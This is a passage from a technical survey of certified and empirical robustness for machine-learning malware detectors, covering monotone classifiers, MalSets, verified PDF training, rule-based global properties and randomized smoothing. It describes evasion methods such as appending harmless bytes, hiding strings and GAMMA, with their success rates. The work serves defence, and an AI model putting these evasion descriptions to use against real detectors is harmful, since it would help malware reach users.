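| Classifier | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, Ember | Robustness, Ember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Neural network, monotone | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
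| Boosted trees, ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Boosted trees, monotone | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With Ember's features, the monotone classifiers were less robust than the ordinary ones. With the 40 features, no attack evaded them, as the proof implies, but their AUC was 16 to 21 points lower, which is a very large loss. The ordinary classifiers had already resisted almost every attack with these features, so monotonicity added almost no measurable robustness, though it did add a guarantee against stronger attacks.

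Fleshman and colleagues trained two detectors, each with and without negative weights, on the raw bytes of two million Windows files. One was a linear model that looked for particular six-byte sequences. Adding the 41 most harmless-looking sequences got every malicious file past the version with negative weights and none past the version without them.

The other detector was MalConv, the neural network that Lucas and colleagues also attacked. An attack that appended bytes got 95.4% of malicious files past the ordinary version and 0.6% past the constrained one, although the researchers had expected zero for the constrained version. MalConv reads a fixed length of 2.1 million bytes and fills any unused space with a padding symbol. The malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to use padding as weak evidence of malware. Appending anything, even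 random bytes, replaced some of this padding and lowered the score.

Fleshman and colleagues suggested preventing the padding from influencing the score. Padding may not be the only problem, since *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other studies also evaded the constrained MalConv by appending content. It attributes this to MalConv's embedding layer, which converts each byte into a list of numbers and prevents the network from being monotone even if all its weights are non-negative.

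The constraint lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4% for MalConv and from 95.5% to 91.1% for the linear model. Most of the loss came from missed malware. The linear model's malware detection rate, for example, fell from 98.7% to 88.5%. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, tried softer constraints to recover the lost accuracy. But the proof no longer applies if adding a feature can lower the score even slightly, because an attacker may be able to add many such features.

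### Building features that can only rise

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues kept about half of an existing set of about 200,000 features for Windows programs. The features came from the program files and from sandbox records of what the programs did. For each type of feature, they considered whether an attacker could easily change it and in which direction.

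They redesigned several features so that cheap changes could only raise them:

- An attacker can easily load a library when the program runs instead of listing it in the file. Incer and colleagues therefore used one feature for each library, whichever way the program imports it.
- An attacker can switch from one packer to another, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer.
- A count of file operations becomes a series of yes-or-no features, such as "opened at least 32 files". Opening more files can't turn any of them off.
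- A feature for each trusted signer is 1 if that signer has *not* signed the program. Removing a signature then raises the feature, and attackers would find it hard to obtain a genuine one.

The researchers dropped network addresses and mutex names because attackers can replace them. They also dropped short sequences of API calls because an attacker can remove a sequence just by adding a call. If a program calls A and then B, inserting C between them removes the sequence "A, B".

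Execution logs also suit this approach. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, a new line in a program's log can raise its malicious score but never lower it. The detector can therefore stop a program as soon as its score crosses the threshold, without waiting for later activity.

Incer and colleagues tested their detector on 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on earlier scans and tested on the 40,000 that followed. On average, an ordinary classifier using all the features detected 74.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%. The monotone classifier using the reduced features detected 61.9% at a false positive rate of 1.0%.

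Incer and colleagues describe this drop of about 13 percentage points as the "cost of security". The comparison changed both the features and the classifier, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from each. They also ran no attacks, so their security claim depends on the proof and on their judgement of what attackers can easily do.

### Running a monotone classifier beside an ordinary one

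A defender can recover most of the lost detection by running a monotone classifier alongside an ordinary one and flagging any program that either flags. When Incer and colleagues tried this on one of the five dates, the monotone classifier detected 56% of malware, the ordinary one 69%, and the two together 73%, at a false positive rate of 1.1%. The ordinary classifier alone could detect about as much at a similar false positive rate. However, an attacker limited to the assumed changes could hide only the extra 17% of malware, not the 56% that the monotone classifier detected.

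Microsoft adopted this arrangement in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, after reading the research by Incer and colleagues. Its monotone models find less malware overall than its ordinary models, but they catch some attacks that the ordinary models miss because of harmless-looking content. Microsoft reported that by about 2019 it had three monotone classifiers in use, and that one of them blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Its account does not include a false positive rate.

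Microsoft's models ignore digital signatures. The company describes attackers who impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates, so a valid signature is not always good evidence that a program is harmless. Incer and colleagues' features are safer than a general check for valid signatures because they accept only well-known signers, but they would still fail if an attacker obtained one of those signers' keys.

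### Any robust detector has a monotone form

Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse. If a detector is robust to every modification in M, there is a function g that transforms its features and a monotone classifier that gives the same results as the detector when applied to g(φ(z)).

To see this, let g be the detector's own output, 1 for "flagged" and 0 for "passed". Since the detector is robust, no modification can turn a 1 into a 0, so g can never fall. A monotone classifier that flags an input exactly when g is 1 makes the same decisions as the original detector.

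The published proof uses scores instead of verdicts and assumes that modifications never lower a robust detector's score. This assumption is stronger than the paper's definition of robustness, which allows a score to fall from 5 to 4 if the threshold is below 4. Applying the argument to verdicts avoids the problem.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find g without already having a robust detector. But it does give designers a clear goal of transforming the features so that an attacker's changes can only raise their values.

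### ERDALT and its learned transformation

Gimenez and colleagues' ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation) tries to learn g from examples of modified malware. It starts with perturbation vectors, each recording how one modification changed a program's features. A linear layer L transforms the features, and a monotone neural network classifies the result.

Suppose two features count the single-byte and wide versions of a file-opening call. Replacing a single-byte call with a wide one changes the counts by (−1, +1), and adding a wide call changes them by (0, +1). If L adds the two counts, the replacement leaves the new feature unchanged and the addition raises it by 1. If L gave the wide call half the weight, the replacement would lower the new feature by 0.5, which an attacker could exploit. ERDALT can thus learn to merge interchangeable calls, a step Wang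 and colleagues did by hand.

Training minimises three losses:

- The first measures errors in separating malware from harmless programs.
- The second penalises L if it gives a negative output for any recorded perturbation vector.
- The third encourages each new feature to depend mainly on one original feature.

The robustness proof assumes that the set of possible perturbation vectors is finite and that the defender knows them all during training. Any attack is then a sum of known vectors, δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ. Since L is linear and has no constant term, the attack changes the new features by L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ). If every term is zero or more, no new feature can fall, and neither can the monotone network's score.

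Real attacks do not fit this assumption well. Adding 100 letters halves the share of percent signs in a program with 100 characters but barely changes it in one with a million, so the same edit can produce many different vectors. The recorded examples also cover only some of the edits attackers can make. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust and do not claim it is certified.

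They trained it on Ember's features with examples of modified malware and repeated the eight attacks.

| Method | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Linear layer only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Monotone network only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT, with both | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest with adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |
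| Random forest using only features that never fell | 95.2% | 100% |

On its own, the monotone network was less accurate and less robust than the ordinary network, but with the linear layer it reached 96% robustness. The random forest limited to features whose values never fell was still more accurate and more robust. ERDALT can combine byte and string features that this simpler method discards, but that did not produce a better detector here. The attacks again came from the same package as the training examples.

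### How MalSets reads an app

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) proposes MalSets, an Android detector designed to reduce the drawbacks of monotonicity. It uses the same strings as Drebin but treats them differently.

Most Drebin-based detectors use a list of strings fixed during training and ignore all others. A typical list of 10,000 covers only about 27% of the strings in an average app from the test period. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in later apps had not appeared in the training year.

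MalSets processes an app in three steps:

1. A general text model converts each string into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a small neural network reduces these to 200 non-negative numbers. The text model can process any string, including ones that did not exist when the detector was trained.
2. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest number that any string in the app produced.
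3. It multiplies these 200 maxima by non-negative weights and adds them up, with a constant, to get the malicious score.

If S is the app's original set of strings and o is the set that an attacker adds, the maximum at position j changes from rⱼ(S) to the larger of rⱼ(S) and rⱼ(o). The score therefore changes by

Σ wⱼ · max(0, rⱼ(o) − rⱼ(S)),

where wⱼ is the weight for position j. Neither factor can be negative, so neither can the sum. The text model and the small network don't have to be monotone, because they process each string separately and new strings can't change the numbers for the old ones.

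Taking the maximum also helps harmless apps. Suppose ten ordinary strings each produce 0.3 at the same position. Their sum is 3.0, which could look as suspicious as a single dangerous permission, but their maximum is only 0.3.

Constraining only the last layer would not have worked for a conventional network. Herzog and colleagues tried this with DeepDrebin, the neural-network version of Drebin, and APG still evaded it every time. DeepDrebin adds up the strings' contributions in its first layer, where a harmless string can cancel out a malicious one before either reaches the constrained layer.

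### The test on 224,965 apps

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about 10% of them malicious. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and updated it every month by active learning, with 400 newly labelled apps each time. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024.

Each of five attacks could add at most 100 code fragments to an app. Two chose fragments at random, one from all 33,280 available and the other only from those that changed the detector's features. EvadeDroid also tried random fragments but kept only those that lowered the score. The other two were AdvDroidZero and the white-box attack APG.

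None of the attacks got a detected app past MalSets. When the researchers attacked each month's detectors without adding the modified apps to the training data, APG succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against every non-monotone baseline except RAMDA, against which it succeeded 64.4% of the time.

The table compares MalSets with the twelve baselines in a test that was harder for the attacker. APG modified all the malware every month, and the modified apps could be among the 400 that analysts labelled. MonoGBT adapts the monotone trees of Incer and colleagues, and the last row shows MalSets without the constraint on its final weights.

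| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| SecSVM | 26.9% | 5.5% | 85.8% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 7.5% | 79.6% |
| LSE-Forest | 24.2% | 0.2% | 99.3% |
| LightGBM | 38.1% | 9.1% | 80.7% |
| MonoGBT | 23.9% | 23.9% | 0% |
| MalCertain | 29.9% | 2.7% | 90.7% |
| RAMDA | 36.3% | 25.2% | 36.2% |
| HCC | 38.1% | 7.2% | 82.9% |
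| TIF | 39.6% | 1.9% | 96.7% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 17.4% | 55.4% |
| **MalSets** | **38.4%** | **38.4%** | **0%** |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1% | 36.7% | 24.5% |

MalSets had the best F1 under attack and was far better than the earlier monotone detector. Without an attack, DRMD and TIF did better. An F1 of 38.4% is also low. A detector with this score and equal precision and recall would miss more than 60% of malware, and more than 60% of its alarms would be false.

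In the last row, which shows the drawback of monotonicity most clearly, the constraint lowered F1 by 9.7 points without an attack and raised it by only 1.7 points under attack. But the unconstrained version did this well under attack only because analysts could label some of the modified apps. When those apps did not reach the training data, its F1 under APG fell to 2.3%. When they did reach it, F1 still fell to 30.3% if the attacker kept adding fragments until the detector was confident that the app was harmless, which made analysts less likely to review it. MalSets scored 38.4% in all these tests, which makes it more attractive to a defender who can't count on noticing an attack.

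### Where the improvement comes from

The more strings a detector checks for, the less likely it is that a harmless app contains all the ones found in a malicious app. Herzog and colleagues report that this overlap occurs for 32% of malware when the detector uses a list of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% when it reads every string.

The text model may matter less than this suggests. A version of MalSets with a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no text model had an F1 of 40.5%, slightly higher than the full system's, although its confidence scores were less reliable. Replacing the maximum with a sum lowered F1 by only 2.1 points. DeepDrebin with only non-negative weights had an F1 of 13.1%, so much of MalSets' advantage over it probably comes from the network that processes each string and from better training settings.

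### When an addition removes a feature

The absence of any evasion is weaker evidence than it seems. As in the REPLICANT study, the researchers added each fragment's recorded features to the app's original ones instead of building the modified apps. MalSets' formula guarantees that adding features this way can't lower the score, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements the formula correctly.

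In a real app, adding content might also remove a string. For example, if an attacker adds a request for a missing permission, Drebin replaces the restricted API call in its features with a used permission. Herzog and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every original string remains. A defender could make the assumption safer by recording the call the same way whether or not the app requests the permission, much as Incer and colleagues merged the two kinds of import.

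### Attackers who remove or hide content

Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or disguise features, but neither their tests nor the proof covers such attacks. MalSets may be particularly vulnerable to them because it reads every string, including web addresses and component names that an attacker can often replace without breaking the malware. Incer and colleagues dropped network addresses for this reason, and Scano and colleagues' attack hides both kinds of string.

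A monotone detector can still make these attacks harder. In the example, hiding the command execution in the fully padded malware lowers the ordinary detector's score from 1.1 to −0.4. The score of the version without negative weights falls from 3.8 to 2.3, and it still flags the malware. The attacker can't lower that score further by adding harmless content and has to hide the SMS permission as well, which is difficult because Android requires the app to declare it.

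This protection depends on having enough suspicious features that are hard to remove, and training a detector only to resist additions does not specifically encourage it to rely on them. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone classifiers did better against insertions, while classifiers trained to resist both insertions and deletions were more robust against unrestricted attacks.

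## Proofs of robustness within a stated set of changes

The proof for monotone classifiers covers any amount of added content but no removals. Other methods can also prove robustness to deletions and replacements, usually by assuming a limit on how much the attacker changes. A proof holds against every attack within its set of changes, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but gives no guarantee outside that set. It can therefore be less useful than a good test if it leaves out changes that attackers make and the test includes them.

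Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that the defender has proved robust to the stated set of changes. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, which is accuracy against the strongest possible attack using those changes. Accuracy measured under a particular attack is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. Suppose a defender has proofs for 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and the best known attack gets 40 of the 1,000 past the detector. Robust accuracy is then between 90% and 96%, because the remaining 60 files withstood this attack but might not withstand a stronger one. The two limits can be combined this way only if the proofs and the attack cover the same changes.

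### Counting the changed branches of a PDF

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* describes a neural network whose input records whether each of 3,514 structural paths is present in a PDF. The number of changed paths is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, since inserting pages from a harmless document can add up to 1,195 paths at once. The researchers therefore define the distance between two PDFs as the number of subtrees that differ, where a subtree is a branch directly under the document's root, such as /Pages, /Metadata or /OpenAction. Adding pages under /Pages gives a distance of one, however many are added.

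The data contains 42 such branches. The researchers defined five sets of changes:

- **A:** deleting any part of one subtree
- **B:** inserting anything into one subtree
- **C:** deleting any parts of two subtrees
- **D:** inserting anything into up to 41 subtrees
- **E:** inserting anything into all 42 subtrees

Even B allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ feature vectors for /Pages alone. Many of these vectors don't correspond to any working malware. This doesn't weaken the proof, but it can lead to more false alarms.

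### An upper limit on the worst-case loss

Adversarial training relies on a search that may miss the worst change. Verified training instead calculates a number that the worst-case loss can't exceed, then trains the network to reduce it. The objective for a malicious PDF x is

L(x) + max over x̃ in D(x) of L(x̃),

where D(x) is one of the sets above and the calculated limit takes the place of the second term. The two terms have equal weight.

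To calculate the limit, the researchers replace each feature the attacker could change with the range from 0 to 1. They pass these ranges through the layers of the network to get a range for the final score. If that whole range is on the malicious side of the decision threshold, this proves that no change to those features within the range from 0 to 1 can make the network classify the file as benign.

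Simple ranges can be too wide. Suppose one part of a network computes u = 2a and another computes v = 3 − 2a, where a is between 0 and 1, and the score is u + v − 2. The score is always 1. But if the verifier tracks only the ranges of u (0 to 2) and v (1 to 3), it computes a score range of −1 to 3. Symbolic interval analysis, the method in this study, keeps the formulas, so the 2a terms cancel. It still has to approximate the non-linear parts of the network, so it may fail to find a proof for a file that is not vulnerable.

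### What the PDF proofs covered

The table gives certified accuracy on 3,416 malicious PDFs. The monotone detector consists of 100 decision trees.

| Detector | False positives | A: delete from one | B: insert into one | C: delete from two | E: insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training on A and B | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
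| Monotone trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 99.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Verified training on A and B | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Verified training on A, B and E | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |

The paper's main figure, a certified accuracy of 92.27%, is the average over A, B and C for the network with verified training on A and B. The same network scores zero on D and E, and its false positive rate is eight times that of the ordinary network, though still below 1%. Adding E to the training produces proofs for more than half of the files against every set in the table but raises the false positive rate to 1.89%, slightly above that of the monotone trees.

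The adversarially trained network had no proofs for B, and a gradient attack confined to B left 84.6% of the malware detected, so its true robustness to B could be anywhere from 0% to 84.6%. When the same attack could insert content anywhere, 94.7% of the malware was still detected. That figure overstates robustness, because the freer attacker can do everything the restricted one can. The attack's greedy search had evidently missed evasions that it found when it had fewer options. For the network with verified training on A and B, the certified and measured figures for B were much closer, at 91.9% and 99.97%.

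The verifier can also fail to prove robustness that a network has. For a network trained on E alone, it proved resistance to all insertions for 99.2% of files, but resistance to insertions into a single subtree for only 91.9%. A file that resists all insertions also resists those into a single subtree, so the 91.9% figure must be an underestimate.

### Attacks that ignored the limits

The researchers then attacked with an improved version of EvadeML, which could insert, delete and replace any number of objects. It eventually got every malicious PDF past the network that had verified training on A and B, but it had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network.

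A different attack moved the exploit from one trigger in the document to another, which holding conserved features fixed did not prepare a detector for. It got all the malware past the monotone trees by changing at most 10 features. The researchers report that this move did not work against the network trained on A and B, and they consider it covered by those two properties. However, the proofs cover a deletion or an insertion, not one followed by the other, so the network's resistance to the move was measured rather than proved.

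Verified training on properties A, B and E held up best. After three weeks of an attack designed to counter all three properties, the network still detected 44% of the malware. The attack's search had stalled, but the researchers expected that an improved search could lower that figure. In a test of reverse mimicry, which hides malicious code in a harmless PDF, this network detected 50.8% of 250 files and the monotone trees detected 48.8%. The network trained only on A and B detected none.

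### Properties that hold for every input

These PDF certificates all apply to particular test files. As malware changes, the share of new files with a proof may fall, and an attacker can choose to start from a file without one. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, tried to train classifiers whose properties hold for every possible input.

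Let F be the classifier's score, with zero or more meaning malicious, and let g convert the score into a probability. Some features are "low-cost", which means an attacker can change them without much time, effort or money. For any two inputs x and x′, the five properties are:

- **Monotonicity.** Raising feature j alone never lowers the score. If xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features are equal, then F(x) ≤ F(x′). For some features the defender can require the opposite direction.
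- **Stability.** Changing feature j alone, by any amount, moves the score by no more than a constant c, so |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.
- **High confidence.** Low-cost changes can't hide an input that the classifier is sure about. If g(F(x)) ≥ δ and x′ differs from x only in low-cost features, then F(x′) ≥ 0.
- **Redundancy.** The defender sorts low-cost features into groups J₁ to J_M. If g(F(x)) ≥ δ, x′ differs from x only within these groups, and at least one group is unchanged, then F(x′) ≥ 0. The attacker has to change something in every group to evade detection.
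- **Small neighbourhood.** If max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|/σᵢ ≤ ε, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c·ε. Small changes to any number of features have a limited effect on the score.

To decide which features were low-cost for a detector of Twitter spam accounts, Chen and colleagues examined 6,125 advertisements for accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names cost $298. They therefore treated name length as low-cost only for names of five or more characters.

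The strength of a property depends on its constants. With δ = 0.98 and the usual logistic function for g, high confidence means a score of at least 3.9. But the researchers set the stability constant for the Twitter tasks to 8, so changing one feature could still lower a score from 7.9, a probability of more than 99.9%, to −0.1. Their third task, detecting websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers, used a constant of 0.1, which gives a far stronger guarantee.

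### Correcting the model with counterexamples

Chen and colleagues' classifier is a collection of rules, each of which adds a number to the score if its conditions hold. One rule from their mining example adds −1.99 if a website doesn't use WebAssembly, a format for fast code in browsers, and runs at most one web worker, a background process. Training proceeds as follows:

1. A standard learning method adds a decision tree to improve accuracy, and the program converts the tree into rules.
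2. A solver searches for two inputs that break a property. It represents every condition as a variable that is 0 or 1, together with constraints that keep the conditions consistent. For example, a site with fewer than two web workers must also have fewer than three.
3. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for every input. Otherwise it returns a counterexample. In the mining example, a site with WebAssembly and one worker scored higher than the same site with three, although more workers should never lower the score.
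4. The program turns the counterexample into a constraint. If R₁ is the score of the site with one worker and R₂ the score with three, the constraint is R₁ ≤ R₂.
5. The model trains for another pass through the data, subject to this constraint and all earlier ones. The solver then checks it again. Once no counterexamples are left, the next tree can join the model.

For example, if R₁ = 0.9 and R₂ = 0.4, the smallest correction that satisfies the constraint sets both to 0.65. This also fixes other pairs of websites that trigger the same rules, because sites that trigger the same rules get the same score. Rules switch on and off abruptly, so step 5 uses a smooth approximation of them and converts the result back before the next check. Training fails if the constraints contradict each other, but if it succeeds, the classifier is certain to have the properties.

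### The cost in accuracy

The ordinary models in this table are decision trees with no required properties.

| Task and properties | Malicious inputs detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Mining websites, none | 100% | 0.3% |
| Mining websites, four at once | 100% | 3.2% |
| Spam accounts, none | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Spam accounts, monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Spam accounts, stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
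| Spam accounts, high confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Spam accounts, redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Spam accounts, small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| Spam accounts, all five at once | 81.6% | 2.4% |

Chen and colleagues describe the effect on performance as modest. This is fair for spam accounts, where all five properties together lowered the detection rate by 5.4 percentage points. For mining websites, the four properties together raised the false positive rate about tenfold, from roughly two harmless test sites wrongly flagged to 19, although each property on its own left the rate at 0.3%.

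Training is also slow. The median time was 25 minutes for mining websites, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links on Twitter. The spam-link task was the largest, with 422,672 examples. Ordinary trees took a minute. Adversarial training did not provide the same guarantees. The researchers trained neural networks on attacks against each property and found counterexamples for all the spam-link networks and most of the others.

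These proofs concern changes to feature vectors, so they may not cover an action that changes other features as a side effect. Chen and colleagues put an account's tweet counts in one group and the shares of its tweets that contain links in another, and require redundancy between the two. But a spammer who posts many tweets without links changes both groups at once. The redundancy property doesn't cover this, even though it is one of the easiest things a spammer can do.

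### Voting on files with most of their bytes missing

The solver works because the rule-based models are small. Networks that read an executable's raw bytes may have two million inputs, which makes exact proofs much harder. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one and takes a vote. If the vote is decisive, a small change to the input can't overturn it.

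For images, the random alteration is usually numerical noise added to each pixel. This doesn't suit programs, in which a byte is a code and an insertion moves everything after it. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead deletes each byte with a fixed probability p. With p = 0.995, each altered copy of a file keeps about one byte in 200. The network, a version of MalConv, learns from similarly shortened files. It classifies 1,000 copies to reach a decision and another 4,000 to estimate the vote share for the certificate. The copies can't run, so the method doesn't work for detectors that observe a program's behaviour.

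To see where the certificate comes from, let μ be the share of copies that the network calls malicious and ν the share needed to flag the file. Suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and the remaining bytes are the same as they would have been for the original file. In the worst case, every other copy that used to vote "malicious" changes its vote. The new share of malicious votes is therefore at least

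μ − (1 − pʳ).

The detector still flags the file if this is no lower than ν. The largest r for which that is true is the certified radius:

r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋.

If p = 0.995, μ = 0.95 and ν = 0.5, then log 0.55 / log 0.995 = 119.3, so the radius is 119 bytes. With 119 changed bytes, 0.995¹¹⁹ is 0.5507, so at least 50.07% of the votes remain malicious. With 120, the guaranteed share drops to 49.8%.

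Huang and colleagues prove that this radius holds for any mixture of replaced, inserted and deleted bytes. It is slightly larger for an attacker who only inserts. All n inserted bytes disappear with probability pⁿ, and the vote among those copies is the same as for the original, so the new share is at least pⁿμ. With the same numbers, this gives 128 bytes. (The paper counts edits from the modified file back to the original, so its formula for deletions is the one that applies to an attacker who inserts.)

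Because the vote share is estimated from a sample, Huang and colleagues use a cautious lower limit on it. The resulting certificate for a file holds with a probability of 95%.

### What 128 bytes buys

A higher deletion probability gives a larger certified radius but leaves the network with less of the input to classify. At a deletion probability of 0.995, the radius can't exceed 138 bytes, even if the vote is unanimous.

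| Dataset | Deletion probability | Accuracy on unmodified files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

The paper's best-known result is a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, on Sleipnir2 with a deletion probability of 99.5%. A file needs a vote share of about 97.4% to be certified at that radius. Huang and colleagues suggest that malware may be easy to recognise in these datasets, perhaps from clues that survive deletion, such as file size or byte frequencies. Sleipnir2's harmless files all came from a single Windows installation, which may have made them easier to distinguish from malware. On VTFeed, a sample of files submitted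 to VirusTotal, accuracy fell by 12 points for a radius of only 68 bytes.

A defender can increase the radius for malware by flagging a file when 5% of its copies look malicious. To avoid more false alarms, the network then needs a higher threshold for labelling each copy malicious. On Sleipnir2, this raised the median radius for malicious files to 578 bytes while keeping the false positive rate at 0.5%. The radius for harmless files fell to 10 bytes, which doesn't affect evasion.

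Edits as small as 128 bytes are arguably worth defending against. Huang and colleagues ran a set of detection rules for YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for known patterns, and found that in 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes had triggered the rule. Their radius also exceeds the typical size of two attacks that alter a program's headers, which change medians of 17 and 58 bytes. Other attacks change far more. One that moves code around changes a median of 17.2 kilobytes, and with p = 0.995 the probability that random deletion removes all of the changed bytes is about 10⁻³⁷. Another, called GAMMA, adds sections from harmless programs and inserts a median of 2.1 megabytes, so most of what is left in each shortened copy comes from the attacker.

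Huang and colleagues tested the smoothed network against attacks of every size. They used a deletion probability of 97%, which gives a certified radius of at most 22 bytes, so the proofs do not cover most of these results. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | Median change | Sleipnir2, ordinary | Sleipnir2, smoothed | VTFeed, ordinary | VTFeed, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
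| Moved code, white-box | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Slack space and overlay | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| GAMMA | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

Smoothing helped in some cases and hurt in others. The 54.1% for GAMMA on Sleipnir2 also makes the smoothed network look more robust than it is. Of the files that GAMMA had produced against the ordinary network, 99.6% evaded the smoothed one. GAMMA must have searched poorly when it attacked the smoothed network directly, and a real attacker could reuse the files made against the ordinary network.

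Processing 1,000 copies of a one-megabyte file for the vote took about nine seconds on a desktop computer, longer than the five seconds allowed in Microsoft's 2020 competition. Huang and colleagues expect that a better implementation would be faster.

### Giving each chunk of a file one vote

Attackers tend to put new content in a few places instead of scattering it through a program. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) designed the defence in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* around this tendency. It cuts a file into consecutive chunks of, for example, 512 bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote, counting ties as malicious. Classifying a file this way involves no randomness, so the certificate is deterministic rather than probabilistic.

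If an attacker overwrites a continuous patch of P bytes in a file divided into z-byte chunks, the patch can touch at most Δ = ⌈P/z⌉ + 1 chunks. Each vote that flips from "malicious" to "harmless" reduces the margin between the two totals by two. If m chunks vote "malicious" and b vote "harmless", the decision is therefore safe as long as m ≥ b + 2Δ. For appended content, which mostly adds new votes without changing old ones, Gibert and colleagues require only m ≥ b + Δ.

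In a file of 100 chunks whose votes split 80 to 20, the margin is 60. The certificate allows Δ = 30 for a patch, or 29 × 512 = 14,848 bytes, and Δ = 60 for appended content, or 30,208 bytes. The rule for appended content is safe if the new bytes occupy chunks of their own. It allows slightly too much if they also fill a half-empty chunk and flip its vote, because that flip reduces the margin by two instead of one.

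Inserting content in the middle of a file would shift everything after it and change all the later chunks. To prevent this, the defence first pads the headers and each section to a whole number of chunks, so that untouched sections produce the same votes. The detector has to find the section boundaries correctly, so malformed files that Windows and the detector read differently are again a problem.

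Chunk voting is much weaker against scattered edits. In the same example, 15 two-byte patches, each spanning the boundary between two chunks, would use up the allowance of 30 votes by changing only 30 bytes. RS-Del's radius is the same wherever the changed bytes are.

Gibert and colleagues tested the method on Windows programs of up to one megabyte. With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, the method classified 96.1% of unmodified files correctly, compared with 97.0% for the undefended network. The table shows certified accuracy by the size of the change relative to the original file.

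| Size of change | Overwritten patch | Inserted content |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 65.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

For a program of 500 kilobytes, the 20% row corresponds to 100 kilobytes, hundreds of times RS-Del's radius. But the guarantee disappears once the attacker adds as much content as the file originally had, and an attacker can add more. GAMMA's median of 2.1 megabytes is over twice the size of the largest program in this test.

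Within the certified range, certified accuracy is close to measured accuracy. Against an attack that filled slack space and appended content, using 10,000 bytes in all, the chunk-based detector had a measured accuracy of 95.8% and a certified accuracy of 95.4%. The undefended network scored 85.0%, and Gibert and colleagues' version of RS-Del scored 73.8%. The comparison with RS-Del may not be fair. Gibert and colleagues report deleting each byte with a probability of 3%, whereas Huang and colleagues used 97% in their attack tests. At 3%, the certified radius is zero even if the vote is unanimous. The 3% may be an error in the description, but if it is accurate, Gibert and colleagues tested a far weaker defence than Huang and colleagues did.

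### Adding noise only where a network attacker has control

Flow features are numbers, so they suit the original form of smoothing, which adds numerical noise. But adding noise to every feature also tests changes that an attacker can't make, such as altering how many bytes a server sends back. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, preprint, July 2026) adds noise only to features the attacker directly controls. There are 14, 25 or 27 of these depending on the dataset, including ports, flags and the sizes of outgoing packets. The classifier is a language model that reads a flow's features as text.

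If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies vote for the same label, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

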